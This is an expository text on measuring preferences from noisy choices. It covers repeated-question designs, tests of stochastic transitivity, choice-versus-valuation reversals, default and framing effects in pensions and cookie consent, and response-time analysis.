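If noise is the only reason people change their answers, the time between repeats makes no difference, and the changes are concentrated in choices between options they value almost equally. If tastes change, the answers agree less as the time between repeats grows. Someone who randomizes on purpose will switch even when asked the same question twice in a row.

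Repeating a question after both a short gap and a long one can separate noise from changes in taste. Suppose that answers agree 68% of the time within one sitting and 60% of the time a year apart. At a noise rate of 20%, answers agree 68% of the time where the preference stayed the same and 32% where it reversed. If a share $c$ of preferences reversed during the year, agreement is $0.68(1-c)+0.32c$, which equals 0.60 when $c$ is about 22%. With only the two answers a year apart, an analyst could have attributed all the disagreement to noise.

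The same problem affects correlations, which researchers often use to describe how stable risk preferences are over months or years. If the variance of the measurement noise equals the variance of preferences across people, two measurements will correlate at only 0.5 even if nobody's preferences have changed. A low correlation across years is weak evidence of changing preferences unless researchers also know the correlation between measurements taken in the same sitting.

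Answers can drift even within one experiment. Birnbaum reanalyzed data from 18 people who answered the same questions about gambles 20 times each. For 15 of them, two rounds of answers agreed less the further apart they were. The median correlation between agreement and distance was −0.58. With independent noise, about half of the 18 would have a negative correlation, and the chance of 15 or more would be 0.4%. In another experiment, a few people followed one ranking perfectly for at least two rounds of 20 choices and later followed the exact opposite ranking for at least two rounds, a pattern that independent noise would almost never produce.

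These people need not have changed their aims. Birnbaum suggests that participants may understand their own preferences better as they answer. The gambles were also close in value, so a small change was enough to reorder them. In his worked example, lowering one probability-weighting parameter from 0.7 to 0.4 reverses the whole ranking of five gambles.

The evidence for switching on purpose comes from the experiment mentioned earlier, reported in Agranov and Ortoleva's *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization* (2015). Eighty students chose between lotteries with up to four possible prizes. In one part, each question came back several times without warning, with other questions in between, and 90% of students changed their answer to at least one. In another part, each question came three times in a row, and 71% changed their answers. 61% of the students switched in both parts in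 a way that fits deliberate randomization, and 23% switched only when the repeats were far apart, as expected from fluctuating tastes or errors.

Nearly all the switching occurred on the "hard" questions, which made students trade one advantage against another. One of them offered a choice between a lottery with equally likely prizes of 38, 38, 38 and 77 tokens and another with prizes of 16, 16, 94 and 94. The averages differ by 7.25 tokens, and 39% of students switched when the repeats were far apart. Only 6% switched between a lottery paying 17 or 18 tokens and a certain 17, although the averages differ by just half a token. A choice between options with similar average payoffs can still be easy if one option is never worse than the other.

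In a questionnaire afterwards, 79% of the students who had switched between immediate repeats said they had done so deliberately, typically to hedge or diversify. The computer paid for one randomly chosen round, so a student who picked A twice and B once had in effect chosen a mixture of the two lotteries. Raising the stakes tenfold in a follow-up made little difference, and about half of the participants still switched on the one question they faced. In other follow-ups, 34% switched when choosing between payments at different dates and 42% when dividing money between people.

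Agranov and Ortoleva acknowledge that their conclusion assumes utility fluctuates only over longer periods. If it also fluctuates from one moment to the next, that could produce switches between immediate repeats too. The students' stated reasons count against this, but people can invent reasons after the fact. Adeney's *Motivating Mixtures* uses an experiment to separate the explanations for why people mix options. It attributes most mixing to random choice and only a small share to a taste for mixing or an inability to compare. How much switching is deliberate is therefore still in dispute. The agreement formula doesn't apply to deliberate switches, because neither answer is an error.

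### Cyclic preferences or changing rankings

Repeated choices also let researchers test whether preferences are transitive in people who sometimes choose A over B and sometimes B over A. This requires a version of transitivity that applies to how often a person chooses one option over another.

Weak stochastic transitivity requires that if a person chooses A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, she also chooses A over C at least half the time. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, show with an example that someone can violate this while having transitive preferences on every occasion. A professor meets her student at whichever of two places is nearer to her classroom, and she teaches in a different building on each of three days. Ranked from nearest to farthest, the places are ABC on Monday, BCA on Wednesday and CAB on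 Friday. She therefore chooses A over B on two of the three days and B over C on two, but A over C on only one.

The triangle condition allows for changing rankings. A person ranks A above B and B above C at the same time on at least a share $P(A\text{ over }B)+P(B\text{ over }C)-1$ of occasions, and on each of these a transitive ranking also puts A above C, so

$$P(A\text{ over }B)+P(B\text{ over }C)-P(A\text{ over }C)\le 1.$$

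The professor's choices satisfy this with equality, since 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1. If someone's choices come from a mixture of transitive rankings, and they choose A over B 90% of the time and B over C 90% of the time, they must choose A over C at least 80% of the time. If they do so only 70% of the time, no such mixture can explain their choices, even though the choices satisfy weak stochastic transitivity.

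| Chooser | A over B | B over C | A over C | Weak stochastic transitivity | Triangle condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The professor, with three transitive rankings | 67% | 67% | 33% | fails | holds |
| Someone no mixture of rankings can explain | 90% | 90% | 70% | holds | fails |
| Someone whose choices form a cycle every time, in one direction 66% of the time and in the other 34% | 66% | 66% | 34% | fails | holds |

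The dispute over what such frequencies show began in 1969, when the psychologist Amos Tversky reported an experiment with five gambles. The larger the prize, the smaller the chance of winning it. Tversky expected some people to overlook the small difference in chances between neighboring gambles and choose the larger prize. When the gambles were further apart, the same people would notice the difference and choose the better chance, completing a cycle much like that of the buyer of Christmas ornaments. He screened 18 volunteers, kept the eight who seemed prone to such cycles, and asked them about each of the ten pairs 20 times. Some violated weak stochastic transitivity, and he concluded that their preferences were intransitive.

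That conclusion has not held up well. In 1985 Iverson and Falmagne corrected the statistical test and found that only one of Tversky's violations was significant. Regenwetter and colleagues then tested the same data against the triangle condition. Six of the eight people had choice frequencies that violated it, but only one did so by more than chance could explain. They also repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students. Each student answered every question 20 times for three sets of gambles: Tversky's own in current dollars, a set with equal expected values, and a set with prizes such as coffees and movie rentals. Two of the 54 sets of answers violated the condition significantly, both from the same student. At the 5% level, chance alone would produce two or three.

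A test that almost everyone passes may be too easy, as with GARP on budgets that rarely cross. Regenwetter and colleagues simulated people whose true frequencies violated the condition, and their test rejected about 77% of them. But they drew those frequencies at random, and people with cyclic preferences may not have frequencies like those. Birnbaum constructed the person in the last row of the table to make this objection. That person never has a transitive preference but still passes, with nearly the same frequencies as the professor. To tell the two apart, an analyst has to check which answers occurred together in the same round.

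Birnbaum also objects that the triangle test leaves no room for errors. It treats every changed answer as a changed preference, although people do make plain mistakes. Someone who lifts a 100-gram coin and a 105-gram coin once each will judge the lighter one heavier about 20% of the time, and nobody would call that a preference for less gold. His alternative is the true-and-error model. Within one round of questions, a person has fixed preferences, which may or may not be transitive, and each answer goes wrong independently with a noise rate $e$ that depends on the question. Her preferences may differ between rounds. If each round contains the question twice, and she truly prefers option S with probability $q$, then

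$$P(\text{S both times})=q(1-e)^2+(1-q)e^2,\qquad P(\text{different answers})=2e(1-e).$$

The second expression is one minus the agreement formula and doesn't contain $q$. If 18% of the repeated answers differ, the noise rate is 10%, whatever the person prefers. Estimating noise rates this way doesn't assume transitivity, so an analyst can then check whether cycles occur more often than errors alone would produce.

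The two models differ in what they treat as independent, and the answers of Birnbaum's 327 participants can be used to test them. On one question, 71 participants changed their answer when asked again. If each answer had been an independent draw from a mixture of rankings, about 146 would have. The true-and-error model fits this question with a noise rate of 12%, and it fits all ten questions acceptably, while independent draws fit none. This comparison counts against Regenwetter and colleagues less than it seems to, because it pools people with different tastes, so a person's first answer helps to predict her second. Their main results concern individuals, and for individuals the better evidence against independent draws is that agreement fell with the distance between rounds.

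The two sides largely agree about transitivity itself. Birnbaum reports an estimate that about 1% of participants had truly cyclic preferences over three of the gambles, and 77% of his reliable participants gave answers that fit the same transitive ranking. He also points to one of the 18 students, who chose in a cycle over four gambles in 12 of 20 rounds. If preferences are transitive and choices independent, the probability of that many cycles is 0.8%, but the result could still be chance because there are five ways to pick four gambles out of five. Ranyard and Taylor, in *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, are more sympathetic to Tversky. They review six replications and find that many individuals violate weak stochastic transitivity in ways their model predicts. As the professor shows, such violations don't establish cyclic preferences, although a predictable pattern is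 harder to attribute to chance. In most people, then, errors or a changing ranking explain a cycle in repeated choices better than cyclic preferences do.

### Choices against valuations

An experimenter can also measure the same preference by two methods. In a choice task, a person picks between a lottery and a sure amount of money. In a valuation task, she states the sure amount she considers as good as the lottery.

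Asking people to choose between options and asking them to price each one often seem to give different rankings. In 1971 Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found that many people choose a bet with a high chance of a moderate prize over a bet with a low chance of a large one, but then put a higher price on the second bet. The opposite combination is much rarer, so people appear more averse to risk when they choose than when they state a value. Psychologists have read these preference reversals as evidence that people have no stable preferences and construct them to suit the task. Some economists have concluded instead that at least one of the methods is biased.

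Ted O'Donoghue and three colleagues argue in *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* that neither conclusion follows from the disagreement alone. Suppose that a person considers a lottery as good as $14 for sure. Her answers reflect this value plus a normally distributed random error, with a standard deviation of $4 when she chooses between the lottery and a sure amount and $2 when she states a value. If the sure amount is $12, she takes it 31% of the time, while her stated value falls below $12 only 16% of the time, so she looks more averse to risk when choosing. If the sure amount is $16, the figures are 69% and 84%, and she looks less averse to risk when choosing. Her preference is the same in both cases, but more noise moves a probability closer to 50%, so the two methods give the same figure only when the sure amount is exactly $14.

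If a person's errors are symmetric, their probability of choosing the sure amount and their probability of valuing the lottery below it must be on the same side of 50%, but the averages for a group can be on opposite sides. Suppose half of a group prefers the sure amount, chooses it 60% of the time, and always values the lottery below it. The other half prefers the lottery, never chooses the sure amount, and values the lottery below it 40% of the time. On average, the group chooses the sure amount 30% of the time and values the lottery below it 70% of the time, although everyone has a stable preference.

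O'Donoghue and colleagues therefore work out which pairs of averages are consistent with stable preferences, and call these the attainable set. Its size depends on the assumptions. If errors are symmetric and nothing else is assumed, the two averages can differ by up to 50 percentage points, which covers three-quarters of all possible pairs. If errors are also unrelated to preferences, about two-thirds of the pairs remain. If, in addition, preferences are distributed symmetrically across people, both averages must be on the same side of 50%, which leaves half of all possible pairs.

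They applied these tests to 323 experiments from the earlier literature and to 424 from two recent studies in which the same people made choices and stated values. The safer option did better in choices than in valuations in 72% of the earlier experiments and 80% of the recent ones. The table shows how many experiments are incompatible with stable preferences under each set of assumptions.

| Assumptions added to stable preferences | Outside the attainable set: earlier / recent | Significantly outside: earlier / recent |
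|---|---|---|
| Identical errors in both tasks | nearly all | 67% / 55% |
| Symmetric errors unrelated to preferences, symmetric preferences | 45% / 23% | 20% / 12% |
| Symmetric errors unrelated to preferences | 16% / 4% | 9% / 0.5% |
| Symmetric errors | 11% / 1% | 3% / 0% |

Most of the apparent evidence against stable preferences thus depends on assuming that both tasks are equally noisy. Noisier choices could also explain the direction of the usual finding. In the recent studies, about 70% of the choices involved an amount below the average valuation, where extra noise makes people look more risk-averse. But results can easily fall within an attainable set that covers half or more of all possible pairs, so passing these tests is weak evidence that preferences are stable.

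The recent studies allow a stronger test because they record each person's choices and valuations and vary the sure amount while keeping the lottery the same. As the sure amount rises, more people take it. If errors and preferences are normally distributed, the amount at which half of people take it equals the average value of the lottery as measured by choices. Noise makes the share of people taking the sure amount rise more gradually but doesn't change this halfway point, so a researcher can compare it with the average stated value. The 424 experiments form 84 groups, each with the same lottery and different sure amounts, averaging about 815 people per group. The two averages differed significantly in 77% or 82% of the groups, depending on the estimation method.

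Choices showed more risk aversion than valuations in about half of the groupings and less in the other half, so these differences don't support the old view that people are more averse to risk when they choose. The type of question mattered more. When people compared a sure amount with a lottery with two possible outcomes, choices tended to show more risk aversion, by about $2 in expected value. When the lottery had three possible outcomes, valuations tended to show more, by roughly $2 to $3. When people compared two lotteries with two outcomes each, the difference had no consistent direction.

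Another check used people who had stated a value for a lottery close to the amount on offer. Someone who states an unusually low value has probably understated her true value, so she should choose the lottery over that amount more than half the time. In the 1,748 such cases, people took the safer option 55% of the time.

Both results could still come from wrongly assuming normal distributions rather than from unstable preferences. The valuations were lopsided, with a median $2.77 above the mean. The two methods' measurements were also related, with an estimated correlation of 0.31 to 0.42 in the middle half of the groupings. Because noise lowers this figure, the correlation between the underlying preferences must be at least as high. O'Donoghue and colleagues note that this compares well with what economists find when they measure the same people's preferences by one method at two times.

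## Choices between the same options under different framings

Asking someone the same question ten times will reveal much of the noise in her answers, but not the effect of a default that pushes all ten the same way. To separate that effect from her preference, an analyst has to compare choices made under different defaults.

### A rule that never overrules a choice

Bernheim and Rangel (2009), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, propose a cautious rule for combining choices made under different framings. It ranks A above B only if the person never chooses B when A is available, whatever the frame and whatever else is on the menu. If someone takes fruit over cake under every default, the rule ranks fruit higher. If she takes cake when it is the default and fruit when it isn't, the rule leaves the two unranked.

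The rule never produces a cyclic ranking, even if her choices are cyclic. Suppose she picks A over B, B over C and C over A when she sees them in pairs, and picks A when all three are on offer. She never chooses B when A is available, or C when B is available, so A ranks above B and B above C. A and C stay unranked because she has chosen each when the other was available. If the ranking formed a cycle, she would never choose any of the three options when the one ranked above it was available, so she could choose nothing from the full menu. This argument requires the analyst to know, or to predict, what she would choose from every finite menu.

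The rule also never ranks another option on a menu above the one she picks from it, under any frame. Bernheim and Rangel prove that every other rule with this property leaves more pairs unranked, but theirs still leaves many. They describe a shopper who takes strawberry jam whenever only one other flavor is on offer, but takes nothing when there are thirty. The rule can't be used to tell whether thirty flavors may have overwhelmed her or she may be better off without jam.

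An analyst can rank more options by excluding some choices, such as those made under a confusing display, but Bernheim and Rangel want a justification for each exclusion. Choices alone rarely provide one. In the case of the person who plans an investment and then backs out on the day, one analyst might exclude her choice on the day as a lapse of self-control, while another might exclude her plan because she made it too far in advance to appreciate the cost. If both choices count, investing and not investing stay unranked.

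The rule is hard to apply in practice because it requires the same person's choices under several frames, and most records show each person under only one. It also gives no ranking for people whose choices depend on the frame, who are the people a change of default would affect. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, address both problems by making more assumptions.

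### What one choice per person can show

In Goldin and Reck's main example, an internet company wants to use its customers' data to target advertising. If customers have to opt in, 40% share their data. If they have to opt out, 65% do. (The numbers are made up, though earlier research found that opt-out policies do increase sharing.) Each customer sees only one of the two policies. The method makes four assumptions:

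- Frame separability: a customer's preference doesn't depend on the frame. The season is not a frame in a choice between hot chocolate and ice cream, because people want different things in winter and summer. The effort of opting out can be part of a frame, as long as it doesn't change which outcome the customer would rather end up with.
- Frame exogeneity: the policy a customer faces is unrelated to what she would choose under either policy. Random assignment guarantees this.
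- The consistency principle: a customer who would make the same choice under both policies prefers what she chooses.
- Frame monotonicity: if the default changes a customer's choice, it pulls her toward the default. Nobody shares her data only when sharing is not the default.

Call a customer a consistent chooser if she would make the same choice under both policies. Under monotonicity, everyone else follows the default. When the policy is opt-in, followers don't share, so the 40% who do share must be people who would share either way. When it is opt-out, followers share, so the 35% who refuse must be people who would refuse either way. Exogeneity makes the customers under the two policies comparable, so Goldin and Reck can add the percentages. Consistent choosers are 75% of customers and followers are 25%. If $Y_0$ is the share who choose sharing under opt-in and $Y_1$ the share under opt-out,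 the proportion of consistent choosers who prefer sharing is

$$\frac{Y_0}{Y_0+(1-Y_1)}=\frac{0.40}{0.40+0.35}\approx 53\%.$$

The company can identify a customer as consistent only if she chooses against the default, so it still can't identify all of the consistent choosers. A customer who keeps her data private under opt-in might be one of the 35% who would always refuse, or one of the 25% who did nothing.

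The followers' preferences remain unknown. If none of them prefers sharing, 40% of all customers do, and if all of them prefer it, 65% do. The share of all customers who prefer sharing therefore lies between the shares observed under the two policies.

On one view, people swayed by a frame have no real preference on the matter, so only the preferences of consistent choosers count. Goldin and Reck apply this view to a referendum in which the wording of the question sways some voters. Suppose 48% support the proposal under either wording, 22% oppose it under either, and 30% follow the wording. If half the ballots carry each wording, the proposal gets 63% of the vote and misses a two-thirds majority, even though 69% of consistent voters support it. Mixing the wordings evenly doesn't remove their influence, because the voters who follow the wording split evenly and pull the result toward 50%.

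The method can give wrong results when choices are noisy. Suppose that every customer means to accept the default but ticks the wrong box 10% of the time. Then 10% share under opt-in and 90% under opt-out, and the formula implies that 20% of customers are consistent choosers, half of whom prefer sharing, when in fact there are none. Asking each customer twice under the same default would reveal the errors, because 18% of customers would give two different answers.

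### Why consistent choosers may differ from followers

The 53% figure applies to all customers only if followers have the same preferences as consistent choosers. They may differ for at least two reasons. Education or experience may make people less likely to go along with a default and also affect what they want. Or people may ignore a default only when enough is at stake. Suppose that going against the default takes effort that lowers utility by 2 units. Sharing would make 40% of customers worse off by 5 units each, while 20% would gain 3 units and another 40% would gain 1. Customers who would gain 1 follow the default, since 1 unit isn't worth the effort. The rest choose consistently, and only a third of them prefer sharing, although 60% of all customers do.

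In this example, the people who follow the default are nearly indifferent between the options, so the wrong default leaves each of them only slightly worse off. This isn't true in general, since someone who follows defaults because she never reads forms may end up much worse off.

Goldin and Reck express the difference between consistent choosers and the population as a covariance. Let $Y^*$ be 1 for a customer who prefers sharing and 0 otherwise, and let $C$ be 1 for a consistent chooser and 0 for a follower. Then

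$$E[Y^*]=E[Y^*\mid C=1]-\frac{\mathrm{cov}(Y^*,C)}{E[C]}.$$

In the example with stakes, the covariance is −0.16 and $E[C]$ is 0.6, so the population share is 0.33 + 0.27 = 0.60. Researchers who disagree about the psychology of defaults will still agree on the population share if their theories imply the same covariance.

One remedy is to compare people with the same observed traits. Suppose that half of the company's customers have a degree, and that 45% of graduates share under opt-in and 55% under opt-out. For the other half, the figures are 35% and 75%. These average to the original 40% and 65%. Among graduates, 90% are consistent choosers, and 50% of those prefer sharing. Among the rest, 60% are consistent, and 58% of those prefer sharing. If people who follow the default have the same preferences as consistent choosers with the same education, about 54% of all customers prefer sharing.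 The share among default followers alone is about 57%, because most of them have no degree. The adjustment works only if education accounts for the whole relationship between preference and consistency. It is least convincing where people's strength of preference determines whether they follow the default, because data sets seldom record it.

Another remedy is a decision-quality instrument, which changes how easily a frame sways people but not what they prefer. Goldin and Reck suggest time pressure, a ten-digit number to memorize before choosing, or a change in how much paperwork opting out requires. In their worked example, the instrument raises sharing from 40% to 45% under opt-in and lowers it from 65% to 50% under opt-out. Suppose the company achieved this with a simpler form. Consistent choosers then rise from 75% to 95% of customers, and those who share under both frames rise from 40%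 to 45%. The form therefore made another 20% of customers consistent, and a quarter of them prefer sharing.

With the simpler form, only 5% of customers are still followers, so between 45% and 50% of all customers prefer sharing. The 53% majority among the original consistent choosers was therefore misleading. Extending a straight line through the two results (53% when three-quarters of customers are consistent, 47% when 95% are) gives about 46% when everyone is consistent.

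Estimating preferences with an instrument takes a lot of data when the instrument affects few people. With 1,000 customers under each of the four combinations of policy and form, the estimate that a quarter of the newly consistent customers prefer sharing has a standard error of about 9 percentage points, by the formula in Goldin and Reck's *Online Appendix* (2018). If the same 4,000 customers all used the original form, the standard error of the 53% figure would be about 1 point.

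### If some people defy the default

Monotonicity rules out defiers, customers who share only when the default is not to share. Defiers might exist, for instance among people who distrust any company that enrolls them automatically. The formula counts them as consistent choosers because they always go against the default. Random assignment puts equal proportions of defiers under each policy, so the formula wrongly counts half of them as preferring to share and half as preferring not to, which moves its estimate toward 50%. If 10% of customers are defiers, only 30% would share under either policy and 25% would refuse under either, so 30/55, or 55%, of consistent choosers prefer sharing. Without monotonicity, the 53% is only a lower bound on this proportion.

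The bounds for the whole population widen much more. They become

$$\max\{Y_0+Y_1-1,\;0\}\;\le\;E[Y^*]\;\le\;\min\{Y_0+Y_1,\;1\},$$

which in the privacy example means anything from 5% to 100%.

Most people can prefer an option that only a minority chooses under each frame. Suppose that 40% of customers share under opt-in and 45% share under opt-out. These figures could come from a population in which 25% would share either way, 15% share only under opt-in, 20% share only under opt-out, and 40% never share. If everyone whose choice depends on the policy prefers sharing, then 60% of customers prefer it. An observer who saw most customers refuse under both policies would naturally conclude that most prefer not to share, but the customers who share under one policy are not all the same people who share under the other.

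Researchers can test monotonicity directly only by observing the same people under both frames, but the first frame may influence the choice under the second. They can still check whether making an option the default raises the share of people who choose it in every subgroup. A fall in any subgroup would refute monotonicity, but even if the share rises in all of them, each could still include a few people who choose the option only when it isn't the default.

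### Pension enrolment at an American firm

Goldin and Reck applied their method to records that Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea had used in a 2001 study of pension defaults. Until April 1998, new employees of a large health care and insurance firm had to opt in to its pension plan. From then on, the firm enrolled them at a contribution of 3% of salary unless they opted out. Under both policies, the firm added 50 cents to each dollar employees saved, up to 6% of salary. The records cover 4,185 employees hired in the year before the change, of whom 49.1% enrolled, and 5,702 hired in the year after, of whom 85.9% did.

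Under all four assumptions, 49.1% of employees would enroll either way and 14.1% would stay out either way. So 63.2% of employees choose consistently, and 77.7% of those prefer to enroll.

The assumptions look reasonable here, though none is certain. Separability could fail if employees took the default as advice from their employer. Goldin and Reck argue against this because employees the firm hadn't enrolled automatically did not move their contributions toward 3%. Exogeneity depends on the two cohorts being alike. Goldin and Reck consider them similar, but 58% of the later cohort earned less than $30,000, against 48% of the earlier one, and pay predicts both preference and consistency. Monotonicity passes the subgroup check, since enrolment was higher under opt-out in every group they could form by pay, age, sex and race.

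The table shows how the estimates for followers and for all employees depend on what else an analyst assumes.

| Assumptions | Consistent choosers who prefer enrolment | Others who prefer enrolment | All employees who prefer enrolment |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first three, without monotonicity | at least 77.7% | 0–100% | 35.0–100% |
| All four | 77.7% | 0–100% | 49.1–85.9% |
| All four, and consistent choosers are at least as likely to prefer enrolment | 77.7% | 0–77.7% | 49.1–77.7% |
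| All four, and followers have the same preferences as consistent choosers | 77.7% | 77.7% | 77.7% |
| All four, and this holds among employees with the same pay, age, sex and race | 77.7% | 70.9% | 75.0% |
| All four, and within such groups only the stakes decide who follows the default | 77.7% | 56.1% | 69.2% |

The records are evidence against assuming that followers have the same preferences as consistent choosers. In groups with more consistent choosers, a higher proportion of those choosers preferred to enroll. Employees earning over $50,000 were 40 percentage points more likely to be consistent than those earning under $20,000, and the consistent choosers among them were 41 points more likely to prefer enrollment than those in the lower-income group. It would be odd if this relationship were reversed within groups, so Goldin and Reck think it reasonable to assume that followers like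 enrollment less than consistent choosers do.

The last row of the table comes from a model much like the earlier example with stakes. A simplified version treats the whole firm as one group and assumes that the utility gain from enrolling is normally distributed across employees, who all face the same cost of departing from the default. To match the data, the gain must exceed this cost for 49.1% of employees, and the loss must exceed it for 14.1%. These shares imply a mean gain 0.53 standard deviations above zero and a cost of 0.55 standard deviations. About 70% of employees then prefer to enroll, but only 57% of followers do, because followers are closer to indifferent and so their preferences split more evenly.

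A firm choosing its default should focus on the followers, because consistent choosers get the same option either way and the default affects only whether they have to make the effort of opting out. Estimates of the share of followers who prefer enrolment range from 56% to 71%, excluding the row that assumes they have the same preferences as everyone else. Under the four assumptions alone, that share could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. The 77.7% figure is therefore weaker support for automatic enrolment than it appears. The share who prefer enrolment also doesn't measure how much each follower gains or loses.

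In all four groups of employees who were under 30 and earned less than $20,000, a majority of consistent choosers preferred not to enroll. They may have had a good reason, since the firm's contributions became theirs only after two years and many of them soon left. Across demographic groups, the share of employees still at the firm after two years explained over 90% of the variation in estimated preference. Goldin and Reck find this reassuring, but it doesn't rule out that young, low-paid employees also gave too little weight to the future. If they did, some of them would have stayed out under both policies against their own interests, and the consistency principle would count that mistake as a preference because they made it under every frame.

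### Whom defaults move

A Dutch experiment suggests that whether people follow a default depends on which option it is, so an analyst could not identify followers once and use the result for other decisions. De Bresser and Knoef (2025), in *Different defaults affect different groups differently*, asked survey respondents whether they would keep their pension contributions as they were, suspend them or double them, for one, three or five years, with the default option assigned at random. Making a three-year suspension the default raised the share choosing it by 22 percentage points, and the effect was about the same for a three-year doubling. *Heterogeneous default effects on retirement saving*, a working paper on the same kind of choice, puts the share choosing such an option at under 10% when it is not the default. Making unchanged contributions the default added only 6 to 13 points to a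 share of about 60%.

The two defaults with large effects influenced different people. The suspension default had its strongest effect on people with low incomes and high pension entitlements, for whom saving less may well make sense. The doubling default especially influenced impulsive people, but it also influenced patient people and people who don't procrastinate. Carelessness explains the impulsive respondents' choices better than those of the patient respondents, who may have found doubling attractive once somebody suggested it.

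Whether someone is a consistent chooser therefore depends on which defaults the researcher compares. A person who ignores a default of saving more might accept a default of saving less. Estimates of how followers differ from consistent choosers at the American firm, where the default was to start saving, may not apply to a country where everyone already saves a lot. With more than two options, a default's effect also depends on what people would have chosen without it. De Bresser and Knoef found that the same default could raise some people's savings and lower others', because it drew them away from different alternatives.

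Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2025) studied a real counterpart to the privacy example in *Designing Consent*. They had American internet users install a browser extension that, for a week, replaced websites' cookie banners with one of six designs, chosen at random. The extension carried out people's choices wherever it could, so the choices had consequences. With a neutral design, users accepted all cookies 65% of the time on websites the researchers sent them to and 61% on websites they visited on their own.

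It was partly a surprise which features of the cookie banner influenced choices. Hiding the option to reject all cookies behind an extra click reduced rejections by 17.8% on the assigned websites and 9.4% in ordinary browsing. Graying out the alternatives to acceptance raised acceptance by less than 2%. The share of participants who accepted on some websites and not on others was 30.8% when the design stayed the same and 68.9% when it varied. Some people's choices therefore differ between websites even under the same frame, perhaps because they trust some sites more. An analyst who treated the website as part of the frame would wrongly classify these people as followers.

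The experiment also illustrates how the consistency principle can fail. In ordinary browsing, the second most common response, after accepting all cookies, was to close the banner without choosing. In the survey, 52.2% of participants believed that this rejects cookies, but most American websites treat it as acceptance. Someone who closes every banner to protect her privacy would share her data under all six designs if the sites kept that default, and the consistency principle would imply that she prefers sharing. Varying what closing the banner does would show that her outcome depends on the default, and asking about her beliefs would show why. Farronato and colleagues did ask participants about their beliefs, and included the mistaken ones in their estimates of how much users gain or lose. In the 2026 version of the paper, they conclude that the friction of choosing affects decisions about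 sharing data more than users' preferences do.

Framing also affects whose data a company collects. Lin and Strulov-Shlain (2025) show in *Choice Architecture, Privacy Valuations, and Selection Bias in Consumer Data* that a banner designed to maximize consent can make the sample less representative.

Some researchers avoid the problem of extrapolating from consistent choosers by removing the default for part of the population. Beshears, Mason and Benartzi (2022) take the pension contributions that people choose without a default as their underlying preferences. They model a default as drawing people from both nearby and distant contribution rates, and use the model to predict what everyone would choose under other defaults. This gives an estimate for the whole population, including people whom a default would sway, but it assumes that everyone chooses what they prefer when there is no default.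 Goldin and Reck doubt that researchers can often count on having a frame in which this is true. Even a form without a default has to list the contribution rates in some order, and the order may sway some people too.

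## Response times as evidence of preference

Choice counts don't show how strongly a person favored an option each time. A logit model fitted to them assumes symmetric noise, so it can rank two options wrongly when the noise is lopsided. Suppose someone gets 1 unit more utility from tea than from coffee on 60% of mornings and 2 units less on the other 40%. She chooses tea more often, so the model ranks tea higher. But the average difference is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 2 = −0.2, which means coffee has the higher average utility. The average matters if the variation is noise around a stable preference, or if somebody has to stock a single drink for all her mornings.

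Lopsided noise can arise naturally. In an example from *Time will tell*, a person chooses between a sure payment of 1 and a lottery that pays 20 with probability 1/20 and otherwise nothing. An amount $m$ gives her utility $m^\alpha$, where $\alpha$ varies uniformly between 0.4 and 1.4 from one occasion to the next. She takes the lottery only when $\alpha$ is above 1, which is 40% of the time. But the lottery's utility ranges from 0.83 below that of the sure payment to 2.31 above it, and is about 0.05 higher on average.

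This result depends on how the analyst compares utility between occasions. In the example, a sure 1 is worth one unit of utility every time. If the prize of 20 were worth one unit every time instead, the same choices would give an average of about −0.05, and the sure amount would rank first. Without some assumption about the noise, choice frequencies don't show which of two options has the higher average utility.

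### Why close decisions take longer

*Time will tell*, by Carlos Alós-Ferrer, Ernst Fehr and Nick Netzer, replaces the assumption about noise with data on how long each choice took. The paper relies on an old finding from psychology that people decide faster when the options are further apart. This holds when people judge which of two numbers is larger and when they choose between colors, lotteries or payments at different dates. People spend the most time on decisions where the least is at stake because it takes longer to discover that two options are nearly tied than to recognize a clear favorite.

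The drift-diffusion model describes how this could happen. While a person decides between A and B, she accumulates evidence about which is better. The running total starts at zero and drifts toward A at a rate $\mu$ that reflects how much better A is, while random noise of size $\sigma$ pushes it up and down. She chooses A when the total reaches a threshold $a$, and B when it reaches $-a$. With fixed thresholds,

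$$P(A)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-2a\mu/\sigma^2}},\qquad \text{average time}=\frac{a}{\mu}\tanh\!\left(\frac{a\mu}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

The drift-diffusion model gives the same choice probabilities as the logit model, but it also predicts response times. Suppose the decision threshold $a$ and the noise $\sigma$ are both 1, and time is in seconds. At a drift of 0.1, a person chooses A 55% of the time and takes 1 second on average. At a drift of 2, she chooses A 98% of the time and takes about half a second on average.

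With fixed thresholds, choosing A takes as long on average as choosing B. In another version, the thresholds move closer together over time, so a person accepts weaker evidence the longer she deliberates. Her later choices are therefore less accurate, and errors take longer on average than correct choices.

### The response-time theorem

Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer's theorem uses a simpler link between utility and time. Response time depends only on the size of the utility difference at the moment of choice, and larger differences give faster choices. If the tea drinker needs two seconds when the difference is 1 and one second when it is 2, her coffee choices all take one second and her tea choices all take two. This indicates that when she does prefer coffee, she prefers it more strongly than she prefers tea at other times.

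Let $p(x)$ be the share of occasions on which a person chooses $x$ over $y$, and let $F_x(t)$ be the share of those choices that take at most $t$ seconds. Define $p(y)$ and $F_y(t)$ in the same way. The data reveal a preference for $x$ if

$$p(x)\,F_x(t)\;\ge\;p(y)\,F_y(t)\qquad\text{for every }t>0.$$

In other words, whatever the cut-off time, the person has chosen $x$ within that time at least as often as $y$. Every model of this kind that fits the data then gives $x$ at least as high an average utility as $y$. If the person has chosen $x$ strictly more often than $y$ within at least one cut-off time $t$, every such model gives $x$ a strictly higher average utility. The models can have any noise that averages zero, as long as the possible utility differences form a range without gaps.

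The proof turns times into utility differences. Let $D$ be the utility of $x$ minus the utility of $y$ on a given occasion.

1. Since larger differences give faster choices, each cut-off time $t$ corresponds to some size of difference $v$. The person chooses $x$ within $t$ seconds exactly when $D\ge v$, and $y$ within $t$ seconds exactly when $D\le -v$.
2. The condition therefore means that $P(D\ge v)\ge P(D\le -v)$ for every positive $v$. Large differences in favor of $x$ are at least as common as equally large differences in favor of $y$.
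3. The average of $D$ is $\int_0^\infty P(D\ge v)\,dv-\int_0^\infty P(D\le -v)\,dv$, so it can't be negative. If the condition is strict at some cut-off, continuity makes it strict over a range of $v$, and the average is positive.

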